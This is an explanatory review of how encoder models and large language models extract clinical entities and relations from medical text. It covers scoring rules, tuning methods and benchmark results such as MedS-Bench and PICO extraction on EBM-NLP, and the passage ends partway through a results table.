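# How reliably medical and general language models extract clinical information, and what task-specific tuning changes

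## What is clinical information extraction, and which language models do it?

Clinical information extraction is the conversion of medical free text, such as hospital notes, case reports and accounts of drug trials, into structured data that a computer can sort and count. The review *Clinical insights* defines this data as the entities in a set of documents, the relations between them and any other attributes a user wants. Two families of language model do this today. Encoder models, which descend from Google's BERT of 2018, label every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Large language models (LLMs), such as Meta's Llama or OpenAI's GPT series, generate text, so they write out the entities they find.

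Many research projects still get these data from staff who read patient charts by hand, as Chen, He and colleagues note in *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (2026). Systematic reviewers, who pool the results of many trials, need each trial's participants, treatments and outcomes in a table. Drug-safety staff look for harms that followed a medicine, and hospitals need an accurate list of each patient's medicines. Extraction is a costly bottleneck for disease registries and also slows the search for patients who qualify for a study, according to Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*. Tsukiji, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* that about 150 internists built J-CaseMap, a Japanese database for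 diagnostic support, by hand from some 20,000 case reports.

### From a sentence to a record

An invented line from a clinic note about a blood-pressure drug reads, "She started lisinopril 10 mg daily for hypertension and developed a dry cough but no fever."

Named entity recognition (NER) means marking each exact stretch of text, or span, that names something of a given type. With five types (drug, dose, frequency, problem and negation), the line contains seven entities: "lisinopril", "10 mg", "daily", "hypertension", "dry cough", "no" and "fever". Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* that NER is difficult partly because a system must decide where an entity starts and ends as well as what type it is. Whether to include "dry" in the span and which types to use are matters of convention. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Information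 Extraction from Clinical Notes*, marked four main types of entity (problems, tests, drugs and other treatments) and 16 modifiers, with separate labels for a drug's strength, dosage and frequency.

Relation extraction then links the entities in pairs. "10 mg" and "daily" belong to "lisinopril", "hypertension" is the reason for the drug, "dry cough" followed it, and "no" cancels "fever". Together the entities and relations fill a record:

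| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Drug | lisinopril |
| Dose | 10 mg |
| Frequency | daily |
| Taken for | hypertension |
| Adverse event | dry cough |
| Absent | fever |

The note does not state that lisinopril caused the cough. The record can still include the cough as an adverse event, because the term covers any harm that occurs during treatment, whatever its cause. Many users also want a standard code for each entity, for example from SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of clinical terms, so that "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" count as one condition.

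### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a system by comparing its output with a reference prepared by human annotators. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of items in the reference that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

Suppose the reference for a note has 10 entities and a model returns 8, of which 6 match exactly. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. The other 2 each overlap a different one of the remaining 4 entities, as "cough" overlaps "dry cough". Exact matching counts each of these as both a wrong item and a missed one. Relaxed matching accepts any overlap between spans of the same type, so precision rises to 8/8, recall to 8/10 and F1 to 0.89. The model's output is the same in both cases, so a score is hard to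 interpret without knowing the matching rule.

F1 can also hide whether a system's errors are mostly missed findings or false ones. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used open-source LLMs to repeat a chart review of 10,659 adults admitted to hospital in Calgary. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had a mean recall of 0.97 and a mean precision of 0.4. It found nearly every condition the reviewers had listed, but roughly three in five of the conditions it reported were wrong. These figures give an F1 of about 0.57, and a model with a recall of 0.4 and a precision of 0.97 would get the same score.

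Relaxed matching varies between papers. Hu and colleagues require overlapping boundaries, while Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, accept a match if one string contains the other, without checking its position in the sentence. Neither rule is very informative when a model breaks a long phrase into pieces, so Tsukiji and colleagues devised a score that adds up the pieces with a penalty p. For a phrase of length l marked in pieces of lengths a₁ to aₘ, the score is (Σ(aᵢ/l)^p)^(1/p). A ten-character phrase split into two halves scores 1.0 when p = 1, 0.71 when p = 2, and close to 0.5 (the share of the longest piece) when p is very large.

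When there are many entity types, the F1 score also depends on the averaging method. Micro-averaged F1 pools all entities, so common types dominate it. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the scores for each type, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

### How an encoder model labels tokens

The usual scheme for encoder models has three kinds of tag. B (begin) goes on the first token of an entity, I (inside) on the tokens that continue it, and O (outside) on everything else. B and I also carry the entity's type, so n types need 2n + 1 tags, and the five types above need 11. The example becomes:

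She/O started/O lisinopril/B-DRUG 10/B-DOSE mg/I-DOSE daily/B-FREQ for/O hypertension/B-PROB and/O developed/O a/O dry/B-PROB cough/I-PROB but/O no/B-NEG fever/B-PROB

The textbook chapter *Masked Language Models* sets out the calculation. For each token i the encoder computes a vector hᵢ, a list of d numbers that depends on the token and on the words to both sides of it. A small added layer multiplies this vector by a table of weights W, which has d rows and one column per tag. The softmax function then turns the 11 results into probabilities that add up to 1:

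yᵢ = softmax(hᵢW)

The simplest systems give each token its most probable tag. For "cough", I-PROB might get a probability of 0.85, B-PROB 0.10 and the other nine tags 0.05 combined, so the system would choose I-PROB. Encoders split rare words, so "lisinopril" may become three tokens, and systems often use the first token's tag for the whole word. Some systems, including both encoder models that Han and colleagues tested, add a conditional random field, a layer that scores the tags as a sequence and can make an I-DOSE right after an O very unlikely.

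Encoders handle relations as a separate classification problem. *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes a system that replaces the two entities with placeholders and classifies the whole sentence. For the drug and the cough, the input would be "She started DRUG 10 mg daily for hypertension and developed a PROBLEM but no fever", and the output would be one relation type or none. The system repeats this for every pair of interest.

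### How an LLM writes out entities

An LLM needs a prompt. Han and colleagues gave their models a sentence, 109 permitted labels and a set of rules: copy the shortest suitable expressions exactly as written, return an empty list if nothing fits, and output only JSON, a common text format for data. For the example, a correct answer would begin like this:

[{"label": "DRUG", "text": "lisinopril"}, {"label": "DOSE", "text": "10 mg"}, …

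The model produces this answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far, and then adds one token. It stops when it generates an end marker or reaches a length limit.

Models can return entities in different formats, and the choice affects accuracy. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, tuned eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters to use each of five formats. On two general-domain datasets, the average F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 91.9 when the models copied out the sentence with brackets around the entities, and 90.8 when they grouped the entities by type in JSON. It fell to 53.9 when they also had to give each entity's character position, a calculation for which text generation is poorly suited. Without positions, a plain list does not show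 which of two mentions of "cough" an item came from, so software has to search the note if a clinician wants to see the source.

### Invented and missing entities

An encoder model gives each input token exactly one tag, so every entity it marks is a stretch of the original text, and it cannot stop before the last token. It can still make mistakes, such as tagging "cough" as O. An LLM writes its answer as new text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the answer uses only the note's words or lists every entity. Given the example sentence, an LLM could list "fatigue", change "dry cough" to "persistent cough", or stop after "hypertension".

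In Han and colleagues' test of 433 sentences, the untuned Med42-70B, a medically adapted model, returned 569 items with labels that were not on the permitted list. Software can prevent this by allowing only tokens that fit a fixed schema, but the schema in that test restricted only the labels, not the extracted text. Applying the schema changed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008 for seven of the nine LLMs, so bad formatting was not what limited their scores.

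A schema can even add errors. In one experiment in *Padding to k* (2026), a meeting transcript contained a single next step but the schema required at least three, and the model Olmo 3.1 32B added two extra entries. A form that required two adverse events per patient could cause the same error with the lisinopril note. LLMs are also prone to errors with codes, because a code does not appear in the note and the model has to produce it from memory. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) documents SNOMED CT codes that do not exist, and poor entity extraction alone does not explain them.

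Some of the evidence that models end lists too early comes from outside medicine. In *AfriEconQA* (2026), a test on World Bank reports, models from every family often named the first two or three items of a longer list and ended with a phrase such as "among others". *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) suggests that a model writing freely would omit items even with unlimited space, because it has no criterion for when a list is complete.

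Zhan and colleagues compared the errors of a tuned LLM, LLaMA3.1-8B, and an encoder model, BERT-MRC, on a standard news dataset. Their F1 scores were close, at 93.9 for the LLM and 93.0 for the encoder, and neither model produced an entity that was absent from the text. Missed entities made up 45.5% of the encoder's errors and 13.7% of the LLM's. Ordinary words marked as entities made up 11.1% of the encoder's errors and 25.2% of the LLM's. *GPT-NER* (2023) had already described this second type of error in GPT-3, a much older LLM.

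These counts fit poorly with a common argument for encoders. The review *Domain-specific versus general large language models* holds that encoder models suit clinical extraction because the task requires exhaustive, stable coverage of fixed entity types. An encoder labels every token, but one of those labels is O, for tokens outside any entity, and an encoder that assigns O too readily can miss many entities. The comparison that produced these counts used news text, however, and its LLM had also been tuned for the task. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested prompted models on a clinical task, building medication lists from structured health records. It reports higher mean precision than mean recall for every combination of model and data format, so omitted drugs were a bigger problem than invented ones.

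### Further training and prompting

Medical and general language models both start with general pretraining on large amounts of text. Developers can then add three kinds of further training, which differ in the content of their data.

Continued pretraining trains a model further on medical text, using the same task as its original pretraining. For BERT, that task is mainly predicting masked words. According to *Parallel sequence tagging for concept recognition* (2020), the developers of BioBERT took a BERT model already trained for a million steps and trained it for another million on 4.5 billion words of biomedical abstracts. These abstracts contain many drug names and symptoms but no labelled entities.

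Instruction tuning on many medical tasks trains a model on pairs of instructions and good answers. The tasks may include answering exam questions, summarizing notes and explaining test results. Extraction may be one of many tasks or not included. An LLM that has had this training, or continued pretraining on medical text, is a medically adapted model, and one that has had neither is a general-purpose model.

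Task-specific tuning uses labelled examples of the extraction task itself. Encoders train on sentences with a tag on every token, and LLMs train on prompts paired with the correct lists. Han and colleagues tuned their LLMs on 1,672 sentences using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Task-specific tuning can overlap with instruction tuning, as in *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (2025), which covers multi-task instruction tuning where the tasks are themselves forms of extraction. A model can also go through several stages of training. In *Parallel sequence tagging for concept recognition*, BioBERT had its extra pretraining and then task-specific tuning on a corpus of annotated biomedical articles.

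Prompting does not change a model's weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt adds worked examples, such as "He took ibuprofen 400 mg and had heartburn" with the correct list of extracted information. These examples affect only the answer to that prompt. In Zhan and colleagues' tests on news text, all eight LLMs scored far lower with five examples in the prompt than after task-specific tuning.

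One reason is that annotation follows conventions that a model cannot guess from general knowledge. Under that news dataset's guidelines, "Permian" in a phrase about Permian cash prices is "miscellaneous", but even the tuned LLaMA3.1-8B labelled it a location. Another reason is that the right spans are hard to find. In *GLiNER-BioMed*, the medically adapted model OpenBioLLM-70B had a zero-shot F1 of 36.3 on eight biomedical datasets when it had to find the entities and name their types. Its F1 rose to 78.6 when it was given the correct spans and only had to name the types.

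## What did MedS-Bench find when it compared general and medical models?

MedS-Bench is a collection of medical text tasks on which Wu, Qiu and colleagues in Shanghai compared six existing LLMs with one they had tuned themselves. In *Towards Evaluating and Building Versatile Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), they reported that their small open model beat GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 on most of the tasks, including extraction. Its lead in named entity recognition was about 20 points of F1. That result is hard to interpret because some of the test sets were tiny and the tuned model had trained on other items from the same datasets.

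The scores below come from the preprint. *npj Digital Medicine* published a later version of the paper (Wu and colleagues, 2025). The project's public leaderboard, *MedS Bench*, lists the same scores for extraction and NER. The scores are mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced all seven. Later benchmarks are also much larger. BRIDGE, for example, covers 95 LLMs and uses health records, case reports and patient consultations in nine languages (Medical Economics, 2026).

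### The tasks and the seven models

Wu and colleagues rewrote 28 existing datasets as instructions, each with an input and an expected output. Only nine of the resulting tasks test extraction. The others include exam questions, diagnosis and report summaries. Five of the nine, which the benchmark labels "information extraction", ask for one piece of information from a passage. In the drug-dose task, for example, the model receives a sentence and a drug name and must return the dose. The other four are NER tasks for chemicals, diseases and organisms. All nine use text from published abstracts and case reports, not hospital notes.

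Every extraction prompt contained three worked examples, then a definition of the task, then the new input. Wu and colleagues included the examples because even GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 could hardly keep to the required output without them. To limit the cost of the proprietary models, they sampled about 1,500 items from the larger test sets.

Five of the six existing models were general-purpose: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM 2 (7 billion). The sixth, MEDITRON (7 billion), was adapted for medicine. Its developers further pretrained Llama 2 on medical papers and guidelines, then tuned it on multiple-choice medical questions.

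The seventh model, MMedIns-Llama 3, has 8 billion parameters. It started from MMed-Llama 3, which already had continued pretraining on medical text, and Wu and colleagues then tuned it on MedS-Ins, a dataset of 5 million examples covering 122 medical tasks. For each task that they built from an existing dataset, five people wrote three instructions apiece, and GPT-4 paraphrased these to produce more. The training maximized the probability of the reference answer O given an instruction I and a passage C:

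P(O | C, I) = ∏ₜ P(oₜ | o₁ … oₜ₋₁, C, I)

Here oₜ is the t-th token of the reference answer. Because the model is trained to reproduce the reference exactly, it also learns the reference's conventions, such as whether to mark "dry cough" or only "cough".

### Extraction accuracy

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the five information-extraction tasks.

| Model | Mean | Participants | Interventions | Outcomes | Drug dose | Age and gender |
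|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of test items* | | *43* | *43* | *43* | *23* | *1,500* |
| MMedIns-Llama 3 (medical, tuned) | 83.77 | 83.72 | 79.07 | 62.79 | 95.65 | 97.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.41 | 65.12 | 76.74 | 60.47 | 95.65 | 99.07 |
| InternLM 2 | 79.11 | 72.09 | 74.42 | 69.77 | 95.65 | 83.60 |
| GPT-4 | 76.92 | 67.44 | 62.79 | 65.12 | 91.30 | 97.93 |
| Llama 3 | 72.17 | 58.14 | 79.07 | 58.14 | 69.57 | 95.93 |
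| Mistral | 70.18 | 60.47 | 65.12 | 48.84 | 91.30 | 85.20 |
| MEDITRON (medical) | 67.52 | 72.09 | 46.51 | 51.16 | 95.65 | 72.20 |

The two medical models, MMedIns-Llama 3 and MEDITRON, came first and last. MMedIns-Llama 3 had a clear lead only on participants. It tied with the untuned Llama 3 on interventions and came third on outcomes, behind InternLM 2 and GPT-4. MEDITRON matched InternLM 2 on participants and shared the top score on doses, but it did badly on interventions and on the easy task of finding a patient's age and gender.

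The benchmark labels the dose column "ADE" because its sentences come from the ADE corpus, a dataset of adverse drug effects in case reports. Models only have to extract doses, so a score of 95.65 is not evidence that a model can find side effects.

The mean is also a weak basis for ranking models because it weights all five tasks equally, even though their test sets differ greatly in size. One more correct answer on the dose task raises a model's mean by 0.87 points, while one more on the age and gender task raises it by 0.01. Claude 3.5 beat the tuned model on the age and gender task, the only one with a large test set.

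The scoring rule is also unclear. Wu and colleagues define accuracy for tasks with a single correct option, but the three trial tasks (participants, interventions and outcomes) require a model to write out a phrase. Their description of the metrics doesn't explain how to score a phrase that only partly matches the reference.

### How much 43 test items can show

A score of 83.72% on 43 items means 36 correct answers. A different sample of 43 items from the same source would probably have given a somewhat different number, and a confidence interval estimates how different. The Wilson interval suits small samples and shares near 0 or 1. For a share p of n items it runs between

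(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 36 of 43, p is 0.837, the midpoint is (0.837 + 0.045) ÷ 1.089 = 0.810, and the half-width is 1.96 × 0.0607 ÷ 1.089 = 0.109. The interval is therefore about 70 to 92%. The same calculation for other scores gives:

| Task and model | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, MMedIns-Llama 3 | 36 of 43 | 83.72 | 70 to 92 |
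| Participants, InternLM 2 and MEDITRON | 31 of 43 | 72.09 | 57 to 83 |
| Participants, GPT-4 | 29 of 43 | 67.44 | 53 to 80 |
| Outcomes, InternLM 2 | 30 of 43 | 69.77 | 55 to 81 |
| Outcomes, MMedIns-Llama 3 | 27 of 43 | 62.79 | 48 to 76 |
| Drug dose, the four leading models | 22 of 23 | 95.65 | 79 to 99 |
| Drug dose, Llama 3 | 16 of 23 | 69.57 | 49 to 84 |

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good. Because all the models answered the same questions, a paired test, which uses only the items where two models disagree, is more sensitive. Wu and colleagues report totals rather than item-by-item results, but the totals are enough to settle the comparison on participants, where MMedIns-Llama 3 had five more correct answers than the next best models. The evidence for its lead would be strongest if it got right everything they got right, plus five more items. If the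 models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a 5–0 split in either direction would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. Any further disagreements would weaken the evidence, so the 12-point lead misses the usual 5% threshold however the answers were distributed.

The lead over GPT-4 is seven items, and its significance depends on how the items split between the two models. A 7–0 split would have a probability of 1.6%, an 8–1 split 3.9%, and a 9–2 split 6.5%. InternLM 2 leads the tuned model on outcomes by three items, which is far too few to rank them.

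Pooling the three trial tasks gives a slightly larger sample, in which MMedIns-Llama 3 got 97 of 129 items right, InternLM 2 got 93, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 each got 84. InternLM 2, the best general-purpose model, was given only three examples of each task and got four fewer items right than the tuned MMedIns-Llama 3.

In a few comparisons, the models' intervals do not overlap. On interventions, MEDITRON got 20 of 43 right, with an interval of 33 to 61%, while Llama 3 and MMedIns-Llama 3 each got 34 right, with an interval of 65 to 89%. On age and gender, the interval is 98.4 to 99.4% for Claude 3.5 and 96.7 to 98.3% for MMedIns-Llama 3. This 1.5-point gap on 1,500 items is better established than the 12-point gap on 43 items.

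### Named entity recognition

Each of the four NER tasks had 1,500 test items, so chance affects the scores much less. Scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. BC4Chem and BC5CDR are collections of annotated biomedical abstracts, and Species-800 contains 800 abstracts annotated for organism names.

| Model | Mean | Chemicals (BC4Chem) | Chemicals (BC5CDR) | Diseases (BC5CDR) | Organisms (Species-800) |
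|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMedIns-Llama 3 (medical, tuned) | 79.29 | 90.78 | 91.25 | 54.26 | 80.87 |
| GPT-4 | 59.52 | 54.84 | 67.62 | 53.20 | 62.43 |
| InternLM 2 | 45.69 | 41.21 | 41.51 | 37.11 | 62.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.56 | 22.98 | 40.77 | 24.05 | 14.45 |
| Llama 3 | 23.62 | 19.45 | 37.83 | 25.30 | 11.90 |
| Mistral | 16.53 | 15.56 | 32.09 | 12.17 | 6.31 |
| MEDITRON (medical) | 1.96 | 1.98 | 4.11 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

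The tuned model's leads over GPT-4 on chemicals, 36 and 24 points, are far too large to be due to sampling error. On diseases it leads by 1.06 points, and the two models can reasonably be treated as level. A proportion near 54% on 1,500 items has a Wilson interval of about 2.5 points on either side, though this is only a rough guide because F1 is not a simple proportion.

MEDITRON's mean of 1.96 is probably a poor measure of its medical knowledge. It returned the right dose in 22 of 23 sentences, so it could read a passage and copy from it. Its developers had tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions, which is very different from listing every entity in a fixed format. MEDITRON's NER row on the leaderboard is blank.

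Claude 3.5's score of 25.56 is just as odd, since the model led on age and gender. Another of its MedS-Bench scores suggests a problem with output format. When asked whether a given answer fitted a question about a research abstract, Claude 3.5 scored 11.54%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between yes and no, while InternLM 2 scored 99.23%. Wu and colleagues publish no error analysis that could confirm this explanation.

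GPT-4's scores depend heavily on the set-up. *BioMistral-NLU* (Fu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4, also given three examples, had an F1 of 78.2 on BC5CDR chemicals and 63.9 on BC5CDR diseases. MedS-Bench reports 67.62 and 53.20. These gaps of more than 10 points, ten times the tuned model's lead on diseases, may come from differences in prompts, test samples and scoring.

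### The advantage of training and testing on one dataset

MMedIns-Llama 3 was adapted to medicine and also tuned on the specific tasks in most of these tests. Its 122 training tasks include the participant, intervention, outcome and dose tasks. Wu and colleagues split those datasets 9 to 1 to keep test items out of the training data, which implies roughly 390 training items for each trial task and 210 for doses. The training tasks also include NER on BC4Chem, BC5CDR chemicals and Species-800. The other models were given three examples per prompt.

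Medical knowledge is unlikely to explain why MMedIns-Llama 3 was far better than GPT-4 at marking chemicals. Wu and colleagues also tested both models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and GPT-4 answered 85.8% correctly while MMedIns-Llama 3 answered 63.6%.

It had also learned the habits of each dataset's annotators, which differ even between corpora on the same subject. *Biomedical named entity recognition using deep neural networks with contextual information* notes that "pain" and "necrosis" count as diseases in BC5CDR but not in the NCBI disease corpus. A model that marks "pain" as a disease is therefore right on one test and wrong on the other. Developers sometimes exploit these habits openly. *VANER* (2024) describes a model that is given the dataset's name in its prompt so that it can match that dataset's style.

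The disease result fits this explanation but does not prove it. The tuned model's lead over GPT-4 almost disappears on diseases, and the list of training tasks contains no disease counterpart to the BC5CDR chemical task. The list does include a different task that involves extracting diseases from the same corpus, so the model had probably seen some of the corpus's disease labels. Higher scores are possible on this corpus, since *Exploring the Effectiveness of Instruction Tuning in Biomedical Language Processing* (2024) reports F1 scores of 82.0 to 86.7 on BC5CDR diseases for the models in its main comparison.

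Han, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *MedINST*, measured the same-dataset advantage more directly. They tuned Llama 3 8B twice, each time on 100,000 examples of biomedical tasks. The first version's examples came from a pool that excluded the 32 tasks in their benchmark, and the second's came from a pool that included those tasks' training data. They compared both versions with untuned Llama 3 and GPT-4o, which each had two examples in the prompt. The means below are simple averages over the benchmark's 13 NER tasks and mix two ways of computing F1.

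| Model | Mean F1, 13 NER tasks | Tasks on which it beat GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, untuned | 28.5 | 1 |
| Llama 3, tuned on other tasks | 62.1 | 8 |
| Llama 3, tuned with the test datasets' training data | 72.5 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 54.9 | – |

Tuning on other biomedical tasks accounted for most of the improvement over the untuned model, about 34 points. Adding the test datasets' own training data contributed another 10. That second step matters more in the comparison with GPT-4o, because it raised the tuned model's lead from 7 points to 18 and changed which model scored higher on four of the 13 tasks. On one of those four, BioNLP-2011-ID, GPT-4o scored 68.6, compared with 51.8 for the version tuned on other tasks and 76.3 for the version with the dataset's own training data.

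The true advantage may be larger than 10 points. The benchmark's 32 tasks include NER on BC5CDR and the NCBI disease corpus. The tasks that link the entities in those corpora to standard codes are not in the benchmark and stayed in the training pool, so the first version may have learned some of the same annotations from them.

Tuning can also improve extraction on a corpus that the model has not trained on. Fu and colleagues tuned BioMistral, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, on 33 datasets and tested it on others, including BC5CDR. Its F1 on BC5CDR chemicals rose from 45.0 to 89.9, close to the 91.25 of MMedIns-Llama 3, which had trained on that corpus. Its F1 on diseases rose from 33.7 to 67.0. Chemicals may have improved more because the 33 datasets included BC4CHEMD, another corpus of chemical names, or because chemical names are easier to delimit than diseases. The two studies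 sampled and scored differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that MMedIns-Llama 3's lead on chemicals in MedS-Bench did not come entirely from learning BC5CDR's annotation conventions.

This model still had trouble with entity boundaries. In one case it marked "Id - 1" where the reference had "mouse Id - 1". When Fu and colleagues switched to relaxed matching, its F1 rose by an average of 15.5 points across five NER datasets. A model trained on a corpus has had the chance to learn such boundaries, and exact matching gives it credit for them.

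Fu et al. and Han, Fang et al. both found gains on unseen datasets, mostly for kinds of task that the training had covered. Wu et al. looked for the more demanding ability to perform kinds of clinical task absent from the training, and did not observe it. They suggest that 122 tasks may be too few to produce it.

The problem is older than LLMs. According to *We are not ready yet*, recently developed disease recognizers had all been trained and tested on the NCBI corpus, BC5CDR or both. *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition and normalization* warns that scores from a single corpus most likely overestimate how well a tool performs on other documents. The same effect appeared with clinical notes in *Pooling annotated corpora for clinical concept extraction*, where taggers trained and tested on the same collection had exact-match F1 scores of 0.79 on one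 collection and 0.58 on the other. Training only on the other collection lowered these scores to 0.40 and 0.38. Compared with training on the same collection alone, training on both lowered F1 by 4 points on the first and 12 on the second.

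## How well do models find participants, interventions and outcomes in trial reports?

MedS-Bench tested PICO extraction on only 43 items per element. Larger tests mostly use EBM-NLP, a corpus of about 5,000 abstracts of randomized controlled trials. On these abstracts, a small LLM tuned for the task reached an F1 of about 79 for participants and interventions, and 74 for outcomes, in 2026. Such scores are hard to interpret because even medically trained annotators often disagree about where an element starts and ends. On full papers, recent models are much better at finding single facts, such as the number of patients, than at linking a numerical result to the right comparison.

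### The EBM-NLP corpus

*A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (Nye, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses abstracts mainly on cardiovascular disease, cancer and autism. Its intervention category includes comparisons, such as a placebo, so the corpus has three categories instead of four.

Annotators first highlighted every span with information about one element. A participant span, for example, can be a long phrase that gives the number of children in a trial, their diagnoses and their ages. Annotators then marked the informative pieces inside each span, such as "Fourteen" and "children", and gave them detailed labels, such as sample size and age.

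For the first stage, Nye and colleagues hired 579 lay workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. At least three workers annotated each abstract, and the researchers combined their answers with a statistical model that estimates each worker's reliability. Two medical students marked the spans in a test set of 200 abstracts, and three freelancers with medical training, most of them doctors, added the detailed labels.

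Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance. It equals (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of words on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If each annotator marks 20% of the words, chance alone would lead them to agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of words. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.22 ÷ 0.32 = 0.69.

| Comparison | Participants | Interventions | Outcomes |
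|---|---|---|---|
| Two medical students, whole spans (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Three medical freelancers, detailed labels (kappa) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Combined lay labels against the students' labels (F1) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Neural baseline model from 2018 (F1) | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The result in the third row affects every model trained on the corpus, because models learn from the lay workers' labels but are tested on the students' labels. A model that copied the lay workers perfectly would therefore get an F1 of only 0.59 on outcomes. The lay workers also marked more text, averaging 26.5 intervention words per abstract against 14.3 for the experts.

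### Why outcomes are harder to mark than interventions

Nye and colleagues found that most disagreements concerned the length of a span. An invented abstract illustrates the problem:

"We randomly assigned 120 adults with type 2 diabetes to metformin or placebo. The primary outcome was change in HbA1c from baseline to 12 weeks. HbA1c fell by 1.1 points with metformin and 0.2 points with placebo. More patients had nausea with metformin."

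The interventions, "metformin" and "placebo", are single names, so an annotator has little reason to include the words around them. The boundaries of the main outcome, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar, are less clear. An annotator could reasonably mark "HbA1c", "change in HbA1c" or "change in HbA1c from baseline to 12 weeks". In the third sentence, "fell by 1.1 points" might count as part of the outcome or as its result. Nausea is also an outcome, although the abstract never introduces it as one.

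If the reference has the eight-word version and a model returns only "HbA1c", exact matching gives no credit and relaxed matching gives full credit. Scoring word by word gives a precision of 1/1, a recall of 1/8 and an F1 of 0.22. The short answer is incomplete for a reviewer who wants to combine this trial with others, because they also need the time point.

### Results from 2024

In *Evaluation of large language model performance*, Feng, Ronzano and colleagues (2024) tested four general-purpose LLMs and a medically adapted one on BLURB, a set of 13 biomedical datasets that includes EBM-NLP. The table gives the mean F1 (0 to 100) on EBM-NLP with short instructions and with longer ones that could include a description of each label.

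| Model | Short instructions | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.49 | 31.11 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 28.42 | 24.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.78 | 20.46 |
| Zephyr-7B | 14.32 | 13.36 |
| MedLLaMA-13B (medical) | 10.80 | 10.29 |

Feng and colleagues included no worked examples in this test because they would have made the prompts too long for some of the models. The models therefore had no way to learn how long the spans in the corpus usually are, and the longer instructions did not help.

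GPT-4 scored highest among the large language models on 11 of the 13 BLURB datasets, but it trailed PubMedBERT, an encoder model with task-specific tuning, by 16 to 32 points on the named entity recognition datasets and by 25 to 41 on relation extraction. MedLLaMA did worse than the general-purpose models on most tasks other than question answering. Feng and colleagues suggest that its developers' focus on question answering may have made it less adaptable.

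In *AlpaPICO*, Ghosh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) measured how much examples and tuning help AlpaCare, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with extra training on medical instructions. Without examples, it scored close to zero on EBM-NLP. With three examples chosen for their similarity to the test sentence, its F1 was 47.2. Task-specific tuning raised it to 64.8, and the same kind of tuning brought the general-purpose Llama 2 to 60.5.

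The encoder BioLinkBERT-Large was still well ahead at 74.2. The tuned LLM's main weakness was recall, which was only 49.0 on outcomes despite a precision of 85.9. Its F1 was lowest for interventions, at 56.2, compared with 62.4 for outcomes and 75.9 for participants, so outcomes are not the hardest element for every model.

### The 2026 comparison of prompting and tuning

Hao, Duan and Wang (2026), in *Advancing Evidence-Based Medicine for Population, Intervention, Comparison, and Outcome Element Recognition*, compared prompt engineering (improving a model's instructions) with task-specific tuning. They used only the general-purpose Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and gave it two tasks. The first was to classify whole sentences from the PubMed-PICO (76,713 sentences) and NICTA-PIBOSO (6,025) datasets as being about participants, interventions or outcomes. The second was to extract spans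 of text from EBM-NLP, and the model searched each text once per element.

One prompt gave the model two worked examples, another gave it a step-by-step reasoning procedure, and the third gave it several lines of reasoning to follow. The step-by-step prompt had the best average, so Hao and colleagues used it for tuning. They tuned in three ways: low-rank adaptation (LoRA); QLoRA, which works the same way but stores the model's original weights in 4 bits each to save memory; and "freeze" tuning, which trains only the model's last two layers. They ran every experiment three times and averaged the results.

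The F1 scores for sentence classification were:

| Method | PubMed-PICO: participants | Interventions | Outcomes | NICTA-PIBOSO: participants | Interventions | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples | 66.1 | 24.5 | 77.5 | 33.3 | 7.6 | 68.4 |
| Step by step | 77.1 | 70.4 | 84.5 | 48.3 | 46.4 | 84.7 |
| Several lines of reasoning | 54.8 | 21.5 | 41.6 | 54.6 | 20.2 | 40.5 |
| LoRA | 91.7 | 87.7 | 92.8 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 96.6 |
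| QLoRA | 91.6 | 87.7 | 92.7 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 96.4 |
| Freeze | 91.4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 96.0 |
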